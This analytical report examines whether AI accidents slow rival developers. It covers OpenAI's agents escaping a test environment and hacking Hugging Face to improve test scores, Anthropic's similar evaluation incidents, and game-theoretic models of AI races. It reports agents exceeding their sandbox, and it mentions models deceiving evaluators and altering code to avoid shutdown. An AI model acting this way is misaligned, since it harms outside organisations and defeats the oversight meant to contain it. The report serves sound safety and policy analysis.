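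Companies continued to pursue the business despite the lawsuits. xAI launched flirtatious animated companions in July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued Character.AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, saying the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

### Did users leave?

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in early August 2025, just before the Raines sued. It had 800 million in October and 900 million the following February. The lawsuits may have driven some users away, but far more people joined.

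Google's Gemini grew faster, from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Google had released a hugely popular image-editing tool on 26 August, the same day the Raines sued OpenAI. The growth therefore isn't good evidence that people left ChatGPT out of fear, since those who came to Gemini to edit photographs probably had not.

Some users were attached to GPT-4o, the model blamed in the lawsuits. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, shortly before the Raines sued, so many subscribers complained that the company brought it back within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, after the lawsuits had become well known.

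People do change chatbots quickly when something angers them. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, hours after the government cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that American removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Because switching was easy, the steady growth after the suicide lawsuits is better evidence that most users did not see those deaths as a reason to leave.

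### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps choose targets and reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

Newsweek reported in November that officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

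Claude rose in the app store the same weekend, but its new users were reacting to the dispute with the Pentagon. Customers can avoid the firm responsible for an accident only if they know which firm it is. In Minab, those possibly responsible include the military, Palantir and Anthropic, and an AI developer's rivals are unlikely to win business from a failure that may have been an officer's mistake.

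### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In the clearest case, nobody died. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In mid-July 2026, the agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They reached its internal systems and database in an attempt to do better on the test. They also used a few accounts on other online services.

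There was little dispute about who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

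Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also quotes his view that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. This view suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on companies sharing their models.

People at competing companies wanted more information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, asked OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the coding company Replit, told Forlini (2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*) that the whole industry had to prepare for more such incidents. Like airlines after a crash, these firms did not publicly use the accident to advertise their own safety.

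### Anthropic searched for the same fault

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the first day of the review and published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

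The six runs were about one in 23,500, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The earliest incidents dated from April, three months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them. Because OpenAI had published a basic account, Anthropic could act within two days, while gene-editing companies did not learn of the girl who died in Shanghai for 16 months.

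Anthropic commended OpenAI for the report but said its own case was different. A misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run Anthropic's tests had left them with an open internet connection, so Claude did not have to break out. Claude's instructions also wrongly described the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model misbehaving. Waymo had similarly distinguished itself from Uber in 2018, but Anthropic was also admitting to accidents of its own.

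Outsiders may have paid less attention to the differences between the two cases than to their resemblance. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) presented the news as coming just days after OpenAI's. A rival that searches honestly for the same fault can find it, and one company's accident then becomes a problem for the whole industry. A firm that cares mainly about its image therefore has a reason not to look.

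### What the break-in cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", meaning research on the most capable models.

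OpenAI also put more resources into safety. It isolated risky experiments from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to all testing and reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is a large and continuing use of chips that could otherwise train new models.

Some of the delay would have happened even if OpenAI's agents had never left the test environment. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its coming model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety rules, first published in 2023, required stronger protections in that case. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

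OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after admitting responsibility. By comparison, Uber's cars had stayed off public roads for nine months. However, nobody had died at Hugging Face, and no regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A rival with looser limits could have won some of OpenAI's customers. But in June, before the break-in, Anthropic had released a restricted version of Mythos, its own strongest hacking model, so its restrictions cannot have been a response to OpenAI's accident.

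### Calls for a slowdown

The accident strengthened an existing campaign to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the campaign to April, when Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

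More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system for slowing development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped write the petition. He called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

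OpenAI may have had mixed motives for supporting a common slowdown. If an accident delays one firm by several weeks, a rule that delays every firm protects that firm's position. Critics also doubted that OpenAI would accept binding rules. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

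By mid-August, the columnist M.G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), compared AI development to a car race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But Siegler noted that developers had no formal agreement to slow down. The apparent pause ended within weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and five days later it announced that an even stronger model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

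These advances caused much of the alarm that followed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no developer had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, by the Reuters reporters Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), also describes a rapid series of events in September, two months after the break-in.

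Within nine hours on 12 September, the heads of four competing companies endorsed a slower pace. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted rules that favoured them.

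Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The break-in had created some of that work. Companies postpone share sales for many reasons, though, so it is impossible to tell how much the break-in influenced the decision.

### What governments did

Before the accident, the US government was already moving towards checking models because of Mythos. In August it was briefing companies on a plan to evaluate the most capable models before release. But it opposed a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not.

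On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop new models. An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) predicts that the Accord will not slow the companies down.

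The Accord applies the same promises to the company that had the accident and to companies that did not, and it carries no penalties. In both respects it resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The break-in probably made companies more willing to sign, but the Accord followed September's alarm so closely that the two influences are hard to separate.

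California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack and called it a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. The courts must still decide whether OpenAI broke the law. If California wins, other developers will have a better idea of what safeguards a court expects of them.

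### Outside assessors

After the July incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic asked METR for an independent review. Both later gave outside assessors a more permanent role. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

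The accident did more to bring about this arrangement than any other change at a rival, except Anthropic's review of its own tests. Amodei had also called for outside evaluators in his September essay, so the July incidents were not the only reason. The arrangement partly resembles INPO's visits to nuclear plants, but an AI developer has less to lose than a plant's owner by ignoring its assessors' conclusions.

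### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect it better against theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

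*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". OpenAI's accident and Anthropic's own three incidents may still have influenced what Anthropic considered safe enough. But four months had passed, models had become much more capable, and Amodei had publicly promised to go more slowly. Counting the six weeks as time that Anthropic lost because of Hugging Face would be a mistake.

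Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Anthropic had been less willing to fall behind. It dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

The table lists the main delays since the break-in. The September entry for GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Reuters.

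| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it delayed or stopped | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability | OpenAI's disclosure, then similar incidents of its own |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, its largest planned run for longer | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Development and release of Astra | Astra's hacking ability |
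| September | OpenAI | Sale of shares to the public | Safety work still to do |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Higher standards, with no incident involved |

Only the two-week pause and Anthropic's halt to its tests can be attributed mainly to OpenAI's accident. Anthropic's halt is the only delay in the table that the accident clearly caused at a rival, and it affected safety testing, not the training of a new model.

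### Did OpenAI's rivals gain?

Anthropic overtook OpenAI on some financial measures in 2026, but its rapid growth began before the July accident and so cannot have been a response to it. Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year in February and more than $30 billion a year in early April. OpenAI's sales were about $2 billion a month at the end of March, or $24 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through their partners differently.

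A small shift of customers after July would be almost invisible because the companies' sales are growing so fast. Their combined sales were running at about $54 billion a year in early April. The writer Benjamin Todd put the total at $100 billion by July, which implies growth of more than 20% a month. If the break-in had cost OpenAI 3% of its sales, growth at that rate would have made up the loss in less than a week. Unless the companies publish weekly or monthly sales, outsiders can't rule out a shift of that size.

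There is also little reason to expect a large shift of customers to rivals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI without the protections in the versions customers use. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said those protections would have prevented the incident. A customer who left for Anthropic would also soon have read that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations.

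Release dates do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic gained a lasting lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It then shelved GPT-6.1, which gave Anthropic some more time, but OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's test results. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

Investors did not abandon the industry after the accident. They had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. When Anthropic began trading in November, it was worth $1.5 trillion, about four times its February value. Most of that increase probably reflects its sales. OpenAI had no share price to compare. Anthropic might well have listed first even without the accident, because it had applied before OpenAI did.

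## Would a disaster at one developer slow an AI race?

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 delayed some of OpenAI's own work but hardly any of its rivals'. Many people who fear advanced AI expect a worse accident to do more, and hope for a warning shot that frightens every developer, or every government, into slowing down. Others think developers would carry on or even speed up. No AI accident has yet been bad enough to settle the question, so most of the evidence is arguments, mathematical models and one experiment.

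### What a warning shot might do

The hopeful view is that a disaster would make an abstract danger visible and lead governments to impose rules on all developers, so that none had to slow down alone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes this as the expectation that a "Chernobyl moment" would lead to global cooperation. The American drug law passed after the thalidomide scandal is a precedent.

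Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of frontier AI, warn against relying on a disaster to slow the race in *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Covid-19 could have started with a laboratory leak, though researchers still dispute this, yet in 2025 experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions in most of the world.

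People may also fail to recognise a warning. According to *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, AI models in research settings have deceived evaluators and changed code to avoid being shut down. Similar behaviour has appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as "glitches". Even after an obvious disaster, people might blame one company's management, as Cruise's own investigators did.

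A disaster could even give developers an argument for going faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies insist that they must "rush ahead" to build an AI that can stop pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could claim that a smarter model would have noticed. A rival of the firm that had the accident could similarly argue that a careful developer should get to the next model before a careless one does.

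Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a small disaster might still lead to a ban on superintelligent AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligent AI could use an unrelated AI accident in the same way. On this view, the response depends at least as much on what people have prepared beforehand as on the accident itself.

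Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they contrast AI companies with NASA. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced it to its probable causes, and NASA later landed six crews on the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't investigate their failures this way because nobody understands what happens inside a model. But Anthropic traced its 2026 incidents to an internet connection that should have been closed, a fault every other developer could look for. Finding out what inside a model led to harmful behavior would be much harder.

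### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone won't slow the race. In the model, two developers compete to deploy an AI that surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost, I. The AI is safe with probability p. If it is safe, it is worth V; the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, each developer loses D, whichever one built it.

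Leader's payoff = (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Follower's payoff = S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

A developer wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − p) × D, so subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is:

V > I / ((1 − 2S) × p)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. Each developer then wants to deploy first as soon as the AI is worth more than 10 / 0.80 = 12.5, regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

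For example, if the AI is worth 20 and each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Both lose on average, but the leader loses 6 less. If each developer loses 200 in a catastrophe instead, the expected payoffs are −34 and −40, and the leader is still 6 better off.

A developer with no competitor would wait until the AI was worth (10 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.80 = 37.5, the point at which it stops expecting a loss. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because competition makes developers deploy there at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, so the region grows.

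Nuclear deterrence works differently because both countries can expect to survive if neither attacks, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In Tan's race, a developer that waits is no safer, because its rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

If one developer's decision to wait led its rival to wait too, nobody would deploy. A developer could then avoid the catastrophe by holding back, and the size of D would matter again. Tan, however, argues that once a race has started, each side has to assume that the other will keep going.

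### When a rival looks less safe

Tan's result changes if a developer thinks that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Letting the rival go first then means a higher chance of catastrophe, so D no longer cancels. If the winner takes everything, the value at which the developer deploys is:

threshold = (I − D × (own safety − rival's safety)) / own safety

A developer with a lower threshold deploys sooner, because its AI doesn't have to be worth as much. Suppose I is 10, D is 100, and the developer gives its own AI a 0.80 chance of being safe and its rival's 0.75. The threshold is then (10 − 100 × 0.05) / 0.80 = 6.25, half of what it would be if the developer thought the two AIs were equally safe (12.5). An accident can change the threshold in several ways.

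| What the developer believes | Own safety | Rival's safety | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.80 | 0.75 | 100 | 6.25 |
| The rival is less safe than it seemed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Both are less safe than they seemed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Only its own AI is less safe | 0.77 | 0.75 | 100 | 10.4 |
| A catastrophe would be worse | 0.80 | 0.75 | 120 | 5 |

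If the accident discredits only the firm that had it, the rival hurries. The rival's threshold drops from 6.25 to 2.5, and would reach zero if its rating of the other firm's safety fell to 0.70. The firm that had the accident may slow down. If it once rated its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75, and now rates its own at 0.72, its threshold rises to about 18.

An accident that reveals a flaw in every developer's technology has little effect either way, raising the threshold only from 6.25 to about 6.5. This case most resembles what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to find similar incidents of its own. A developer that doesn't check its own systems for the fault is more likely to conclude that only its rival has a problem.

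These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a real accident would change developers' opinions of each other. But many developers believe they are safer than their rivals. Tan notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all justified building powerful AI partly by arguing that someone less responsible would otherwise build it first.

### If the second developer still gets something

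Tan makes the extreme assumption that the winner takes everything. The threshold for equally safe developers would rise from 12.5 to 25 if the follower got a quarter of the prize, and to 62.5 if the follower got 40%. If the follower got half, neither developer would have any reason to go first.

Tan's imaginary social planner, who counts the harm to both developers, would also deploy at 62.5. Tan therefore favours a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits from very powerful AI. An accident that led developers to sign one would slow the race, even if they learned nothing new about safety from it.

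OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars, so the present market doesn't look like a contest with one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies entering a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The race may also never end, but they add that companies in an endless race still want to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small.

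Gan assumes a milder advantage for the leader. Each month of lead in the model multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would lower a lab's chance from 33% to about 31%. Gan chose the size of the advantage to make the model's labs race at an assumed speed, so these percentages are not measurements.

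Tan would reply that today's market is a poor guide, because the first company or country with superhuman AI could dominate all the others. Developers who believe this will act as though the winner takes everything, even if they are wrong.

### Disasters that rivals survive

The assumption that everyone suffers equally is harder to defend for a warning shot than for a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the industry. In such a catastrophe, a careful developer gains nothing from having avoided the mistake. Rivals survive a warning shot, and the damage often falls mainly on the company responsible. The accidents in self-driving cars, aviation and medicine did not end those industries.

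The same subtraction works when the losses are unequal. If the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes:

(I + (1 − p) × (deployer's loss − rival's loss)) / p

Suppose again that deployment costs 10 and the AI is 80% likely to be safe. The switching and contagion rows below use the losses from the earlier example of a firm choosing whether to buy a safety measure.

| Effect of an accident | Deployer's loss | Rival's loss | Threshold |
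|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone suffers equally | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Customers switch to the rival | 100 | −60 (a gain) | 52.5 |
| Contagion, one rival | 40 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Contagion, twelve rivals | 40 | 5 each | 21.25 |

As in that example, switching makes a developer more careful than contagion does. When there is only one rival, and an accident would hurt that rival more than the developer that deployed, contagion even makes the developer hurry. So the prospect of an ordinary accident can make developers careful even if the prospect of extinction does not.

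*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a disaster takes away the winnings only of developers that took the risk. In each round, a careless developer may also be found out, and a careful competitor then gets the whole market. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1, and the careless developer works 1.5 times as fast. The careful developer then earns more a round than the careless one if the chance of exposure is above 37.5%. This calculation leaves out the much larger prize for finishing first, which can still make the risk worth taking.

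Tan makes an exception for accidents that bring liability, a cost that only the company deploying an unsafe AI has to pay. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the threshold from 12.5 to (10 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.80 = 25. A liability of 200, twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, raises it to the planner's 62.5. Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still help.

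There might be no courts left after a catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money before they deploy. A developer would lose its deposit if it released an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In the equations, the developer pays only when the AI is unsafe, so they understate how strongly such a rule would discourage uncertified releases. Ordinary lawsuits, such as California's against OpenAI, come after the harm, but they too can make an accident cost the firm responsible more than its rivals.

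An accident may also give a rival time. Tan shows that a developer can stop worrying about being overtaken if it knows that its competitor can't deploy for a long while. It can then wait for 37.5 instead of 12.5. If an accident visibly stops one of two leading developers for a year, the other could use that year for safety work, provided the delay is real and no third developer is close behind. Tan also warns that a developer about to lose the race might rush out an unsafe system in a last attempt to win.

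### When developers would pause together

Some researchers think developers would rather stop if the others stopped too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about countries racing to build superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other holds back. But if superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, a country that trusted the other to hold back would have no reason to build it. The paper calls this a trust dilemma. A disaster could help solve it if both sides learned from it how dangerous the technology was, and each knew the other had learned this too.

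*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of full development speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

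A leading firm can therefore lower the danger by slowing down, which isn't possible in Tan's model. Whether it does so depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a single rate of disaster. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The two thresholds for the rate of disaster are (1 − g) × (a − b) and (1 − g) × a.

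With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't both keep to a safe pace, because either would do better by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they might race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In this example, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the danger from 0.4 to 0.7 would make a joint slowdown possible but not certain. Raising it to 1.2 would do more. Faster safety research also helps because it lowers both thresholds. If g were 0.9, they would be 0.1 and 0.2.

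In the version where firms slow down, the lagging firm keeps developing at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. A firm that had lost months to an accident would therefore hurry, and its rival might let it catch up. But if the leader is already far ahead of what safety research can handle, it keeps racing.

The disaster in this model ends the game for both firms, so neither can profit from the other's mistake. The result doesn't show that firms would slow down after an accident at one of them that sent its customers to the other. For that to happen, the accident would have to convince them that a far worse one was likely.

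Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to maintain. AI developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. The longer a firm can break the agreement before its rival notices, the bigger the lead it can build. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of danger, the slowdown lasts only if the rival notices soon enough.

Trust matters for the same reason. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In this second model, stopping is permanent and each firm suspects its rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. An accident could reduce trust further if it made the firm responsible look reckless.

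Better monitoring doesn't always help at first. If firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes the better choice again only when detection is fast enough.

### What if one developer drops out?

A bad enough accident could remove a competitor from the race, as a crash helped to do to Cruise. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which every firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes the race more dangerous. By the same reasoning, losing a competitor would slow the race as a whole even if the surviving firms took over everything it owned.

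They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that quits would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. If an accident reduced the number of firms below the critical level, the survivors would expect to gain from success and have more reason to protect that gain.

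Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate the programming side of AI research until it outperforms the best human experts in every field. In the model, three labs racing through this period take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

| Labs racing | Computing power each spends on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
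|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

An accident that closed one of three labs would thus slow the other two a great deal, but this depends on how Gan counts the danger. In the table, the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each of two labs accounts for half of it instead of a third. Gan also considers an alternative in which each lab's danger stays the same however many labs there are, and closing one then weakens the pressure to race much less. With three labs, a lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 8.3 percentage points. With two labs, that threshold drops to 5.0 in the main version but only to about 7.5 in the alternative.

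### When only one developer slows down

More often, the firm that had the accident survives and works under restrictions, as OpenAI did in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think rivals would slow down too if one firm could convincingly commit to caution. After an accident, a court order or a regulator's ban could serve as that commitment, because the firm couldn't easily escape it.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs almost stops its research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three labs to the same slow pace would reduce it to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down, speed up or not react, depending on how large the prize is compared with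 everything else they stand to lose.

In Gan's model, even a rule much stricter than the White House Accord would not slow the race if each lab could still choose its speed. If every lab had to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would take computing power from their customers and raise research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but faster research would offset part of the benefit.

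Bad news about safety research could also make the labs hurry. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, racing labs would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, because waiting would improve safety less. The chance of catastrophe would be 89%. A warning shot showing that existing safety methods don't work could therefore speed up the race instead of slowing it as people hope.

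### An experiment with players who fall behind

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by having 338 online participants play companies in two-player races. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

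The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected participants' general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but it did not.

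The strongest of the other patterns was that players copied each other. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times higher in the most complete model. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

The evidence about the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it seemed to reverse slightly among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

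The game also differs from an AI race after an accident. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and it came at the end, so no player had to decide what to do after seeing an opponent have an accident. Still, if players who fall behind take more risks, the danger after an accident may come from the firm that had it, because it has lost time and may cut corners to catch up. Its rival may then cut corners too.

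### Would rivals believe the warning?

If a developer discovers a danger before it causes an accident, rivals could suspect the developer of exaggerating the danger to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

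The labs can get stuck waiting for stronger and stronger evidence, because acting on a warning could make them fall behind in the race. Even a compelling warning may then not lead them to act together. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence makes joint action less likely, because its rival learns to distrust what it is shown. The model predicts that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it itself.

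An accident with an outside victim is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face itself reported the July attack, so rivals had little reason to think OpenAI had invented it, and Anthropic could check its own records for the same problem. Anthropic would have had more trouble checking a competitor's claim that an unreleased model was too dangerous to develop further.

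## What decides whether rivals are hurt or helped, and where do frontier AI developers stand?

Boeing's crashes, which airlines blamed on the software in one model, helped Airbus's share price. The withdrawal of Merck's Vioxx soon hurt Pfizer, even though Pfizer sold the obvious replacement, as doctors came to suspect every drug that worked like Vioxx.

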